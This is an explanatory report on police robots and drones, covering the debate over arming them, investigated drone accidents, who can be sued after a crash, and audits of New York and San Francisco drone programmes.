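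Most of Axon's ethics board had already advised against even a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned over the announcement, and Axon paused the project within days. The following year, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes small indoor drones for police and soldiers. *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023) drew attention to the purchase. The purchase gave Axon aircraft that could be suitable for arming, but it does not prove that the company had revived the plan, since police can also use unarmed indoor drones to search buildings.

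Skydio has also changed its position. In 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. The EFF took this to mean that Skydio would not restrict any of its customers, which goes further than Bry's words, since he was answering a question about the military. Still, a supplier can drop its ethics policy at any time, and the residents a police department serves have no vote on it.

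Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for the autumn of 2026. Its drones are designed to distract a gunman, crash into him or fire irritants at him. The EFF objects that the demonstrations it has seen online mostly involve drones hitting stationary mannequins. It also warns that a gunman shooting at a small moving drone could hit people fleeing behind it. A law limited to police, like Illinois's, would not cover drones that a private company operates in a school.

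### The case for a narrow exception

An armed robot can reach someone whom officers cannot approach without a high risk of dying. In Dallas, officers would have had to advance along a hallway towards a man who had already killed five of their colleagues. Distance also gives police time, because an operator in another room can wait to see whether an armed man puts his gun down, while an officer facing him may shoot out of fear for their own life.

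Police in North Dakota made similar arguments in 2025. Jason Freedman, the police chief in Grand Forks, told lawmakers that robots and drones keep officers at a distance and reduce the risk of unnecessary escalation. Casey Yunck, a sheriff's sergeant, said a department can replace a damaged machine but not a dead officer. Both opposed an early version of the bill that would have restricted drones and robots much more broadly. Most of their examples involved watching, searching or negotiating, none of which requires a weapon.

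The main reply is that distance also weakens the legal reason for killing. Officers who are safely behind cover can often wait if the suspect is alone. An exception makes more sense when the suspect is still shooting at people or is about to kill a hostage, because someone else could die while officers wait. Even then, the pound of C4 that police used in Dallas could easily kill the hostage too, so a robot would need a far more precise weapon for a rescue.

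Newsom's *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) makes a separate case for less-lethal force. A robot that releases tear gas into a barricaded room may force a gunman out without anyone firing a shot, which could well save lives, including the gunman's. The message says only that police "sometimes" use robots this way, and gives no figures on how often they do or how these incidents end. Less-lethal weapons can also kill. Gas is more dangerous in a small closed room, and a rubber bullet can cause a fatal head injury.

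### The case for a ban

Critics fear that police will use force more readily when it carries no risk to them. The Policing Project, a group that studies police rules, warns of "dehumanization", in which an officer finds it easier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person standing nearby. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says police have repeatedly expanded their use of new technology once they have it. It therefore opposes all weapons on police robots and drones, even those a person controls remotely.

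The record so far gives this argument only limited support. Dallas was still the only case of American police killing someone with a robot when the ACLU of South Dakota wrote about San Francisco's 2022 dispute. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had offered police specialised explosive devices for ending standoffs and that departments had not wanted them. But police in Dallas had to build their weapon during the emergency. A department that had bought a ready-made one and trained officers with it might use it sooner, though a single case is not enough to estimate how much sooner.

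An operator also sees less than an officer in the room. The camera may not show a child behind the suspect, and the video arrives late. If the delay is half a second, someone running at 6 metres a second will be 3 metres from where the operator sees them. Supporters can argue that a frightened officer in a dark hallway also misses things, while a robot can carry thermal cameras and record everything for later review. This argument is stronger for a stationary ground robot than for a drone flying fast towards someone. A rule could require the operator to have a clear live view of the target and the area behind it before firing.

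An attacker who takes over a police robot can spy on the police or get in their way, and could shoot them if the robot is armed. The Policing Project lists hacking among its main concerns, along with weapons that misfire and injure bystanders. A separate firing circuit, with its own key and no connection to the robot's main computer, would make a takeover much less dangerous, but it would not stop an attacker from altering the video so that the operator fires at the wrong person.

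The Policing Project argues that the lack of rules is bad for both opponents and supporters of armed police robots. Opponents have no protection against the machines, and supporters risk a backlash after the first serious accident. Police could also lose the unarmed robots they use for search and rescue in such a backlash, so supporters have a good reason to accept strict limits now.

### Carrying a weapon, firing it, and tools that can hurt

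A ban on carrying weapons is the easiest rule to check, because an inspector can look at the machine. But the rule has to cover temporary attachments as well as purchases. The Dallas robot was ordinary bomb-disposal equipment until officers put an explosive on it that night. Bomb squads also need an exemption, like the one in the Massachusetts bill, because they use powerful devices to break open suspected bombs.

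Requiring a person to fire the weapon may not stop software from aiming it. Under North Dakota law, weapons on police robots and drones must not be capable of being "activated autonomously". This plainly rules out a weapon that fires on its own, but it is less clear whether software may keep the weapon pointed at someone while an officer decides whether to fire. If the software switches to the wrong person in a crowd, the officer may decide too late or base the decision on that person. The law could require the operator to choose the target and confirm it immediately before firing. The weapon should also disable itself when the connection fails, because nobody can then call off the shot.

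Some tools fall between equipment and weapons. Brinc has sold a glass breaker that lets police break a window and fly an indoor drone through it. Used that way, it is closer to a crowbar than a gun, though flying glass could injure someone inside. A pilot could also ram it into a person. The Illinois ban does not name glass breakers, so whether one is lawful there depends on whether it counts as a "weapon".

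North Dakota's definitions fit such tools poorly. The state defines a lethal weapon as something "designed to cause serious bodily injury or death", which might exclude an explosive designed to blow open a door, even if police used it to kill someone. Its definition of a less-lethal weapon, read literally, includes almost any manufactured object that is safe in trained hands, such as a loudspeaker.

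It would be clearer to judge a tool by how the police use it. For example, a 2021 proposal in New York City would have banned armed robots and also stopped police from using any robot in a way that was substantially likely to kill, according to Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021). Under a similar rule that covered all injuries, a pilot could break the window of an empty room but could not fly the glass breaker into someone. If a person might be behind the window, the pilot would have to look first or treat breaking it as a use of force, with the usual approval and reporting.

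## Accidents, and who answers for them

Unarmed police machines can hurt people too. Police drones have hit a light aircraft in Canada, a house in Dorset and a child in Kent. Official investigators looked into all three accidents, but their job is to prevent similar accidents, not to decide who should pay compensation.

### The collision near Buttonville

On 10 August 2021, York Regional Police in Ontario wanted an aerial view of an operation involving someone who might be armed. The site was 1.2 nautical miles from Buttonville airport, under the path that planes follow to land. A police pilot hovered a DJI Matrice M210 drone at 400 feet. After more than two minutes, a Cessna 172 carrying a student and an instructor flew into it at about 65 knots. The student and instructor thought they had hit a bird and landed safely with a damaged engine cowling. The impact destroyed the drone.

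The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A21O0069* describes a series of shortcuts. The pilot knew he needed permission from air traffic control but felt he had no time to ask. Requests took an average of nine hours in 2022, and at the time of the collision the system could not prioritize police requests. When investigators later applied to fly at the same spot, controllers refused a request for 400 feet and told them to reapply for 100 feet.

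The pilot also asked a group of officers for someone to watch the drone. One agreed, but nobody explained the job, and that officer spent much of the flight watching the video on a television. Meanwhile the pilot was flying the drone, aiming the camera, monitoring two radios and answering colleagues' questions. The Cessna's crew had announced their position by radio, but the drone pilot did not recall hearing them.

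The drone's receiver could detect only aircraft that broadcast their position, and the Cessna did not. DJI's software normally prompts pilots near an airport to confirm that they have permission to fly, but DJI had turned off this feature at the force's request.

The collision could have been much worse. In Canadian tests on parts typical of large airliners, a 2.6-pound drone did more damage than a 4-pound bird, especially to windscreens. The police drone could weigh up to 13.5 pounds, although the Cessna was flying below the speeds used in those tests.

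Afterwards, York's police began assessing the risks before each flight, revised their checklist, required an observer on every operational flight and wrote a card explaining the observer's duties. The published changes do not include restoring DJI's prompts or having a second person operate the camera, so a pilot may still have too much to do.

### A drone blown away in Poole

Police in Poole, on England's south coast, lost control of the same model on 19 November 2020. *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, reconstructs the flight from the drone's logs. According to the report, one of the drone's two batteries disconnected 24 seconds after take-off. The software then limited how far the drone could tilt, which reduced its top speed. The manual did not mention this limit, and neither the pilot nor the force knew about it.

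The wind rose to 39 miles per hour, above the drone's limit of 27, and carried it away. The pilot repeatedly pressed the return-to-home button. The function eventually started, but the drone was too slow to make progress against the wind. It drifted out of sight and lost its connection. As the battery ran down, the drone began to land automatically, hit a house and came to rest on a balcony about 30 metres from a path where people were walking.

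DJI told investigators that the pilot's screen had displayed a message to land as soon as possible, but he did not remember seeing it. The warnings made no sound and soon disappeared. Even after the wind exceeded the drone's limit, the screen showed only a message to use caution. The disconnected battery still appeared to be 97 per cent full.

The force later switched to a newer model and now has two people check the batteries. The AAIB asked DJI to add a sound to safety warnings, tell pilots to land when the wind exceeds the limit, and explain the hidden speed restriction in the manual. DJI replied that the drone was out of production and its apps were too old to change easily, and it never answered the request about the manual. The AAIB cannot make a company follow its recommendations, and its *UAS DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2024) lists all three as closed, with DJI's response marked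 "Not Adequate".

Loose batteries have affected other police drones. In 2022 a drone fell onto a roof in Bangor, Wales. The AAIB found that its battery had probably disconnected in flight. In May 2025 a Skydio X10 caught fire after landing on a police station roof in Brooklyn. Skydio blamed a worn battery connector and began checking customers' flight data for early signs of wear.

Another New York police X10 fell and burned near a World Cup fan zone in June 2026, without injuring anyone. The police said the drone had malfunctioned. Skydio told the Brooklyn Eagle that the flight logs contained "no evidence of a safety malfunction that could have caused the incident". The cause was still unknown when the newspaper published its story. Skydio's analysis may be correct, but a company that could face a claim should not be the only one to examine the logs.

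### The child in Sheerness, and other accidents with wires

On 2 August 2025, Kent Police launched a DJI M30T drone in Sheerness to look for an assault suspect. It hit an overhead cable and injured a child's hand. According to the AAIB (2026), the pilot reported that nobody had identified the cable as a hazard during the rapid launch. The AAIB's one-paragraph account relies largely on the pilot's information, and the AAIB says it cannot guarantee the accuracy of such records.

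DroneXL (2026) quotes the AAIB's explanation that a full investigation was "unlikely to yield new safety findings". Drone pilots already know that wires are dangerous, but investigators could still have examined why a police crew failed to notice one, and whether pressure to launch quickly contributed. The answers would help any department that sends drones to emergencies.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, opened its own investigation and served a misconduct notice on a special inspector, who is a volunteer officer. Such a notice does not always lead to disciplinary proceedings. The public learned of the accident only after a drone commentator, Ian Hudson, spent months filing information requests, according to the BBC's *Inquiry after child hurt in police drone crash*.

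Automatic return can fly a drone into power lines. In October 2025 an M30T drone in Kettering began flying home because its battery was low, and climbed into power lines before the pilot could cancel the return. In December another M30T was searching for a missing person in County Durham when it began to return. The pilot cancelled the return, took over and hit a power line, the AAIB (2026) reported. The records do not show whether the police operated either drone. Neither a rule to always trust the software nor a rule to always override it would have prevented both accidents.

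An automatic return also works only if the drone has stored its take-off point. DroneDJ reports that a Parrot drone flown by a police pilot never picked up a GPS signal, so it had no stored point and the return function did not work.

### Ground robots

In the best-known patrol robot accident, a private Knightscope K5 weighing about 300 pounds knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, in July 2016. His parents said it then ran over his foot. Knightscope said the robot had swerved to avoid him and that he ran backwards into it. He was not seriously hurt, and the company apologised. No public investigator published a reconstruction like the one for Poole, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the parents' and the company's accounts.

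A police K5 failed in a different way in Huntington Park, California, in 2019. When a fight broke out in a park, a woman pressed its emergency button, and the robot told her to step out of the way. The city's police chief told NBC News that the button was not yet connected to the police department and that calls went to Knightscope. The robot carried police markings, so people had good reason to expect police help from it.

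Robot dogs can slip on slick surfaces, stumble when moving from pavement to sand, or become "confused" by an obstacle, according to CJTTEC. A robot that fails in any of these ways could block officers' way into a building during a rescue, even if it did not touch anyone.

### Who has to be told

In the United States, Part 107, the FAA's ordinary rule for small drones, gives a remote pilot ten days to report certain accidents, including those that cause a serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Under this rule, the loss of a $30,000 drone need not be reported if nobody is hurt and nothing else is damaged. Police flying under a government waiver follow the waiver's reporting terms instead.

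Drone operators, including police, must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, if a drone kills or seriously injures someone or collides with another aircraft in flight. The definition of a serious injury excludes a simple broken finger, so an accident like the one in Sheerness might not qualify, depending on the child's exact injuries. According to *Accident and Serious Incident Reports*, the NTSB and its British and European counterparts also have some discretion over which reported drone accidents they investigate.

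These aviation duties do not cover ground robots. A general law, such as one on workplace injuries, may require a report in some cases, but the United States appears to have no public register of accidents involving police ground robots. Without one, nobody can calculate how often these robots injure people or compare the safety of different models. Robots in two cities could also have the same fault without either police department knowing about the other's case.

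Britain's AAIB received ten notifications about police drones between January 2023 and early December 2025 and investigated six of them, according to its *FOI-00053351 Freedom of Information Act request* (2025). DroneXL reports more than 26,000 police drone deployments in the six months to March 2025. If forces had flown at that rate for the whole period, there would have been roughly one notification for every 15,000 deployments. The true accident rate could be quite different, because forces probably flew less in 2023 and some accidents may have gone unreported.

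More detailed British data exists, but the public cannot see it. The National Police Chiefs' Council has recorded incidents nationally, by severity, since June 2024. It refused a broad request that included this data because answering the whole request would have cost too much, according to its *Freedom of Information Request Reference Number 2609/2025* (2025). The council's letter used the phrase "no single repository" about documents from its drone trials, but DroneXL repeated a claim that applied it to police safety records.

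Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA (2025), says it cannot release accident reports under information law, because people report mistakes more readily when they trust the regulator to protect what they say. That is a good reason to withhold names and statements, but a much weaker one for withholding yearly totals for each type of accident.

### Who can be sued

An American hit by a falling police drone would usually sue for negligence under state law. The claimant must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. An unread checklist or an observer with no instructions, as in York, would be useful evidence. The city often has to pay for a police pilot's negligence at work, but claims against public bodies have short deadlines. A claimant must usually notify the city within 90 days in New York and six months in California. Someone who does not know the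 police were flying the drone could easily miss the deadline.

Official immunity can also block the claim. Many states protect officers' judgement calls but give less protection to someone who neglects a fixed duty. A court might treat launching a drone in a strong wind as a judgement call, but not skipping a compulsory battery check.

Federal civil rights law lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. It is little help after most crashes, because the Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that carelessness alone does not violate the right to due process. It is more useful against deliberate acts, such as stopping a driver. Even then, qualified immunity protects an officer unless earlier court decisions clearly established that similar conduct was unlawful. The first people harmed by a new police technology may have no such decision to cite.

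A supervisor is responsible under this law only for their own conduct, such as ordering a pilot to manage two pursuits at once. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the claimant must prove that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A sufficiently serious failure to train officers can count as such a policy.

The maker may be liable for a dangerous design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. If the Poole drone had injured an American, the silent alerts and undocumented speed limit would have supported a claim of inadequate warning. DJI could have replied that an instruction to land appeared on its screen nearly 11 minutes before the crash.

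When an accident involves an autonomous function, the pilot can argue that the software made the mistake, and the maker can reply that the pilot was supposed to supervise it. The AAIB (2026) reported that in May 2026 a drone pilot surveying power lines in London hit one after relying on an obstacle-avoidance system that was not designed to detect them. A jury in such a case would have to decide whether the pilot should have known about the limitation and whether the maker had explained it clearly enough.

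To prove a design fault, a claimant may need the software version, the maker's test results and an expert who can show that a safer design was practical. An official investigation may not provide this evidence, because federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident's probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can still use some of the board's factual findings.

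### The wrong car

Suppose a drone is following a white car after a robbery, and the tracking software switches to a similar car under a bridge. The pilot radios officers that the drone is still following the suspect. They stop the second car, point guns at its driver and handcuff the driver for 15 minutes before realising the mistake.

The driver's lawyer would need several records to find out where the error arose.

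| Record | What it could show | Whose conduct it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Original video | When the switch happened, from a difference such as a roof rack | Pilot and maker |
| Tracking log | When the software lost the car, how confident it was in the new match and whether it warned the pilot | Pilot and maker |
| Pilot's screen log | Whether the pilot was watching this drone | Pilot and supervisor |
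| Radio recording | Whether the pilot told officers that the match was uncertain | Pilot and officers |
| Body-camera video | Whether officers compared the car and driver with the robbery description | Officers |
| Staff schedule and training file | How many drones the pilot had, and whether training covered lost targets | Supervisor and department |
| Maker's fault reports | Whether the maker already knew of similar errors | Maker |

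If the software displayed a clear warning and the pilot ignored it, the pilot's negligence would be the most obvious cause. If the software displayed high confidence and no warning, the case against the maker would be stronger, though the pilot could still share the blame if the video clearly showed a different number plate. If the pilot was handling a second pursuit under the department's normal staffing plan, the driver could argue that the city's policy caused the stop.

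Advertising could also become evidence. sUAS News reported that Skydio has promoted drones that let police "lock on and never lose sight". A lawyer suing Skydio might use that promise to argue that the company should have expected pilots to rely too much on the tracking. Skydio could point to its instructions and the pilot's duty to supervise.

The officers who made the stop might have a good defence. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop a car, and under *United States v. Hensley* (1985) they can generally rely on colleagues who had proper grounds for suspicion. A reasonable mistake about which car to stop does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Their defence would be weaker if the pilot had said the match was uncertain, or if the driver plainly did not fit the description. Officers also need a separate justification for pointing guns, even when the stop is lawful.

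A San Francisco case suggests that officers cannot always rely on a machine. In 2009 a police plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's license plate and identified her car as stolen. An officer stopped the car without checking the plate himself, and police held Green at gunpoint. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unreasonable and refused to grant the officer qualified immunity at that stage.

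The driver of the white car could cite Green's case as a warning against acting on an unchecked match. The city would reply that the officers in that case had a full plate number to compare. Officers following a drone may know only the car's colour and model, so the pilot's exact words on the radio are especially important.

The driver may not know that a drone was involved, because officers might say only that the car matched a description. A lawyer who finds out should immediately ask both the department and the maker to preserve their records. The video may be kept for the robbery investigation, but Skydio deletes audit log entries after 90 days, and the department may have no record of when tracking software was running.

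## What audits and public records show about police compliance

Most people filmed by police drones will never sue, so judges see only a tiny share of flights. Auditors, elected officials and readers of public records can look at many more. In 2024, New York's inspector general for the police tried to find out whether officers were following their own drone policy, but could not tell because the police had supplied flight records for only one of the units involved.

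### New York's drone audit

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a draft impact and use policy at least 90 days before using a new surveillance technology and to give the public 45 days to comment. The Act also requires yearly audits by the city's Department of Investigation, an anti-corruption agency that includes the inspector general's office.

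The drone audit, published in December 2024, was mostly a comparison of documents. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024), the auditors compared police policies on drones and thermal cameras with federal aviation rules, internal procedures, training material, purchasing records and manufacturers' manuals. They also met police officials.

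Police drone deployments rose from 136 in 2022 to 2,871 in the first nine months of 2024. The police listed 98 aircraft from six makers, including 41 from Skydio and 40 from DJI, but the list may have been incomplete. A 2019 grant agreement indicated that the police had acquired four drones of two models not on the list, and the auditors could not tell whether the police still had them.

The most basic of the six findings was that unauthorized units had flown drones. The policy allowed only the Technical Assistance Response Unit (TARU), which supplies audio and video equipment to the rest of the force, to operate drones and supervise their flights. Five other parts of the department had run their own drones without TARU's involvement: the Chief of Department's office, the Transit Bureau, the counterterrorism and emergency services units, and the team that investigates highway collisions.

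Under the NYPD's policy, a senior officer had to request each drone flight and the Technical Assistance Response Unit (TARU) had to judge the request. The Transit Bureau's team, however, chose its own flights. The bureau had borrowed its first drone from TARU and by January 2024 was flying it without TARU's staff. The team looked for young people riding on the roofs of trains, mostly after school. When the drone found one, staff stopped the train and showed the parents the video. Pilots who answer emergency calls could also launch without a request, after listening to a 911 call.

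The second finding was that the commander of the police drone team reported to a deputy commissioner, although the policy required the head of the drone programme to report to the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer. The police had formed the team in August 2024 by merging several drone operations.

The policy also left out much of what the drones could do. It did not disclose that the police's six Nightingale Blackbirds can patrol a planned route, recharge themselves and take off in response to an alarm, all without a pilot. Nor did it disclose that some of the DJI drones carried a camera that locks on to a person or vehicle and keeps it in the centre of the picture. The policy stated that the drones used no video analytics, which is hard to reconcile with a camera that recognises and tracks a car.

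The auditors found no sign in the records that police were using these autonomous functions, but the records were incomplete. The police had also announced that drones would fly themselves to emergency calls. (The current policy lists more of what the drones can do.)

Other missing items included 3D mapping, two-way audio and the glass breaker. The glass breaker has legal consequences because a drone that enters through a broken window can film rooms that are not visible from outside. In an emergency, police may do this without a warrant.

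The fourth finding was that the policy reported no known health or safety issues, although Skydio's manuals warned of propeller injuries and burns from hot sensors. Five months after the audit, a police X10 caught fire on a station roof in Brooklyn. The fifth finding, a minor one, was that the policy still required TARU to keep a flight log that a department-wide database had replaced.

The sixth finding limits what anyone can conclude from the audit. The inspector general's office requested records on 21 May 2024. It received some of them on 13 December, five days before publication, and was still missing others. The only deployment records came from the Transit Bureau. The police supplied two of their three federal flight waivers. The missing one governed the drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programme, which made 1,715 of that year's 2,871 deployments, or about 60 per cent.

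The audit showed that the public policy was wrong about who flew the drones and what the drones could do. It could not determine how often pilots broke the rules on where to fly, what to film or how long to keep the video. The missing records prevented the office from ruling out misconduct, but they are not evidence that it occurred.

### What the police changed

The police accepted all ten recommendations in a three-page letter dated 20 March 2025 (NYPD, 2025). The letter sets no deadlines and does not mention the missing records. The police published revised policies in February 2026. Two months later, the New York City Department of Investigation reported in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) that it considered seven of the recommendations complete.

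| | Recommended change to the drone policy | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State that units other than TARU fly drones, and do so independently | Partly done |
| 2 | Describe who approves and supervises flights, and who reports to whom | Partly done |
| 3 | Require a federal pilot certificate for every operator, not just TARU's | Done |
| 4 | List everything the drones can do | Done |
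| 5 | Refer readers to the thermal camera policy | Done |
| 6 | Require an observer when a pilot flies with goggles, unless a waiver applies | Done |
| 7 | Name the units that keep drone data, and their rules | Partly done |
| 8 | Explain that a database now records flights automatically | Done |
| 9 | Disclose health and safety risks | Done |
| 10 | Disclose possible unequal effects on protected groups | Done |

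All ten recommendations call for new wording in one document. None calls for the police to hand over the missing records or for a test of actual flights. The seven completed recommendations show that the police now describe their drones more accurately, which is useful, but they do not prove that pilots follow the policy.

The new police policy on drone video is more accurate than the old one but less protective, because it allows video to be kept for longer. During the audit, the policy was to delete video after 30 days unless someone needed it for a legal purpose. The normal period is now 39 months, about forty times as long. The seventh recommendation remains unfinished because the new policy still does not explain which units hold the video.

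### The robot dog and the subway robot

The same office had found similar problems with ground robots seven months before the drone audit. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2024) covered five technologies that the police introduced in 2023, including new versions of Digidog, the NYPD's name for Boston Dynamics' Spot.

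New York leased a Spot in 2021 and dropped it that April after a public backlash. In 2023 the police bought two, each with a thermal camera and an arm, along with a gas detector and a laser scanner that builds 3D models of a room. By May 2024 the police had used the robots only four times, and the fire department had used one once, after a parking garage collapsed.

The police treated the robot dog as one of several "situational awareness cameras" and added it to the policy for those cameras instead of writing a separate one. The inspector general's office objected that a camera can't open a door or move a suspicious bag. The public also lost its chance to comment, because the police must invite comments on a new policy but not on equipment that an existing policy covers.

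The internal rules for the robot did not match the public ones. An undated internal guide banned officers from arming the robot, but the public policy did not mention the ban, so New Yorkers did not know about it. The guide also left out the public policy's requirement that the Chief of Department approve each use, so officers who read only the guide might not have known they needed approval.

Boston Dynamics warns users to keep people at least two metres from a moving Spot robot and not to use it in homes. Police sent one into a residential building in July 2023. They may have had a good reason, since a robot can be safer than an officer in a siege, but their policy listed no known safety issues.

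The office learned even less about the K5, a patrol robot that police began testing in the Times Square subway station on 22 September 2023. The only record of the trial that police supplied was a deployment plan dated 6 October, two weeks after the trial began. The office asked for the results but had received none when it published its report. An officer was supposed to accompany the 398-pound robot at all times, and police retired it in February 2024. No document shows whether it helped anyone or recorded a crime.

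The K5 was also a poor fit for the policy that covered it. Officers were supposed to request each use of a situational awareness camera, but the robot patrolled the same route every night without a new request.

The police no longer have the K5, so the office has dropped its recommendation to disclose the robot's safety risks. The robot dogs now have their own policy, on remote-controlled tactical robots. The office had called for separate policies since 2022, and the police initially rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations in that year's report. They complied only after the City Council changed the law in May 2025 to require a policy for each distinct technology.

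In May 2024, the office asked the police to add ways to track how officers use each technology, so that someone could check that use against the policy. This recommendation would have helped most with the drone audit, but the law did not require it, and the police still reject it even after the 2025 change.

### San Francisco's approval law

San Francisco relies more on approval in advance. A 2019 ordinance requires city departments to get approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, for a written policy on each surveillance technology. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, an October 2025 review by the San Francisco Controller's Office, the city's chief auditor, counted 53 approved policies, but 31 technologies that the city already had in 2019 still lacked one. The police owned 22 of the 31, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance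 robots.

Departments were supposed to submit those policies by the end of 2019. The city blames short staffing and the pandemic for the delay, but the ordinance gives departments little reason to hurry, because they can keep using existing technology until the Board decides. An advocacy group, Secure Justice, sent the police a formal complaint in 2023 and took legal action the next year.

The auditors found that no single body was responsible for checking compliance. Departments investigate complaints against themselves and report the outcome. The committee that guides them had one full-time employee for this work, while nearby San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time. San Francisco's police had filed six reports on emergency use of technology without an approved policy. Two were late, one by 45 days.

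Some of the regular reports contained almost no information. The fire department's entire account of its drone use was "The technology has been used according to policy." By contrast, San Jose's report on its gunshot detectors classified each of 270 alerts, of which 172 (64 per cent) were real gunfire. San Francisco's police reported only how many alerts their system produced, so readers could not judge from the report whether it worked.

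The auditors sampled one technology from each of about a dozen departments and examined reports from 2022 and 2023. San Francisco's police did not begin regular drone flights until 2024, so the audit is evidence about the approval system, not pilots' behavior.

In March 2024, before the auditors had finished, voters weakened that system by passing Proposition E. Police no longer need an approved policy for body cameras, public safety cameras or drones in vehicle pursuits, even if the drone's video goes through facial recognition. They can also try any new technology for a year before submitting a policy, and then keep using it until the Board decides. Yet the Board must still approve less intrusive devices, such as one that anonymously counts visitors to a park.

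Supporters wanted to reduce paperwork so that police could work faster. The auditors accepted that the old process was wasteful but proposed that the city instead match the level of scrutiny to the risk. San Jose already does this. Its privacy office can approve low-risk uses with little review, but high-risk uses need public meetings and a review by the city council.

The Board of Supervisors refused to make the change. It replied that the committee had "already adopted a risk-based approach in practice" and that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested.

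### How AB 481 works

A California law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which took effect in 2022, classifies remotely piloted aircraft and ground vehicles as "military equipment", even if they are unarmed. A city's police must get the elected council's approval before they acquire such a machine, and again before they use it for a new purpose. The council approves by passing an ordinance that adopts a written policy, which must list each type of equipment and its authorised uses.

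Every year the police must publish a report on how they used each type of equipment, any complaints, internal audit results, any violations of the policy, the yearly cost, the number of machines they hold and what they plan to buy next. They must also hold a public meeting about it. The council reviews the report and can withdraw its approval if the police have not met the law's standards.

San Francisco's police appear to have broken the first of these rules. The city's drone flight data begins on 16 May 2024, but the drone policy that the police sent to the Board is dated 3 September. Unless an earlier approval covered the drones, the police bought and flew the first ones without the permission that state law requires. Voters had passed Proposition E two months before the flights began, but a city vote does not normally override a state law.

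The Board later approved a list of uses, including vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations. The police went beyond this list in their first full year of flights, according to *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a 1 September letter from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office to the civilian commission that sets police rules. The police's annual report for 2025 disclosed about 1,122 drone deployments, and their purposes included patrol, which was not on the approved list.

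The Board accepted that report by resolution in the summer of 2026 and authorised the police to continue the uses it described. The Public Defender's lawyers argue that this was not enough, because AB 481 requires an ordinance before the new use begins. They represent people the police arrest, so they are not neutral, but their reading fits the state law's wording as they quote it. A court would have to decide whether the resolution was valid.

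The annual report's figure of 1,122 is much lower than the city's public flight data suggests for 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) counted more than 1,100 flights from January to August, and the flight data suggests roughly 1,800 more from September to December, for a total of nearly 3,000. The annual report may have used a different 12 months, or counted several flights as one deployment. Whatever the reason, a supervisor who read only the annual report, and not the flight data, could have thought the programme was less than half its actual size.

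### The draft drone order

The San Francisco Police Department's draft order 10.12 would replace the list of approved drone uses with permission to fly in "any situation in which a member may be deployed", except for a few banned purposes such as harassment. Pilots could also close a call without sending an officer to the scene.

Closing calls by drone could save police a lot of time. In the trial of drones as first responders described earlier, pilots decided in about a fifth of deployments that no officer was needed. If someone reports a fight and the drone finds an empty car park, an officer can stay free for a more urgent call.

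The pilot could also be wrong, since one of the people fighting may be lying injured in a doorway that the drone can't see into. The draft neither requires a supervisor to review closed calls nor tells pilots to phone the caller first. Pilots usually close a call because they decided there was nothing to see, so the only record of a mistake might be deleted after 30 days under the draft's rule. A department could measure the error rate by still sending an officer to a small random sample of the calls that pilots want to close.

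The Public Defender objects mainly to drone patrols. When police send a drone to a reported burglary, the report limits where the drone goes, what the pilot looks for and when the flight should end. A patrolling drone has no such limits, so officers can watch people first and look for a reason afterwards. Police in Chula Vista, Corona, Culver City and Woodland rule out drone patrols, and Bakersfield police ban "random surveillance", so a department can evidently run a drone programme without patrols.

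The letter supports this objection with three court rulings. In *People v. Cook* (1985), California's Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to examine an enclosed back garden from an aircraft, and rejected the argument that this was ordinary patrol. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, whose planes had photographed about 90 per cent of the city for up to 12 hours a day. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that looking up even a short period of someone's past movements in a large location database can count as a police search.

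None of these cases involved short drone flights over public streets. In early 2026 San Francisco's drones made about 23 flights a day. If each lasted nine minutes, as in the leaked recordings, the fleet flew for a combined total of about three and a half hours a day, which is far from constant coverage. The Baltimore ruling would be more relevant if the police kept the video and searched it together with number-plate records, because they could then reconstruct where a person had been.

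The draft drone policy does not mention an existing police order that restricts recording at political and religious events. The police replied that the order was "not directly associated with this policy" and that they were "not interested in using this tool to monitor First Amendment participants". They had flown drones over the city's Pride celebrations for more than five hours in June 2024. Crowd safety is a legitimate reason for such flights, and the draft does forbid monitoring people because of their race, religion or sexual orientation. But adding one sentence that applies the existing protest rules to drones would turn the police's stated intention into a rule.

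The EFF also opposed the draft order, citing the rapid increase in flights. The order was still a proposal when the group published its criticism in late September 2026.

The draft provides some oversight through a programme manager, who would keep flight records, check pilots' certificates and make sure that "any audits" take place. But it does not require an audit, and it relies on the AB 481 report to inform the public. The manager would also run the operations that an audit would examine.

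### Chula Vista and access to the video

A drone's flight record shows where it went but not what it filmed. In 2021 Arturo Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked the police in Chula Vista, California, for a month of drone video. The city refused to release any of it, and a trial judge agreed that the state's public records law exempted all the video because it came from police investigations.

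An appeal court disagreed in *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023). It divided the video into three groups:

- Video that belongs to an investigation file is exempt.
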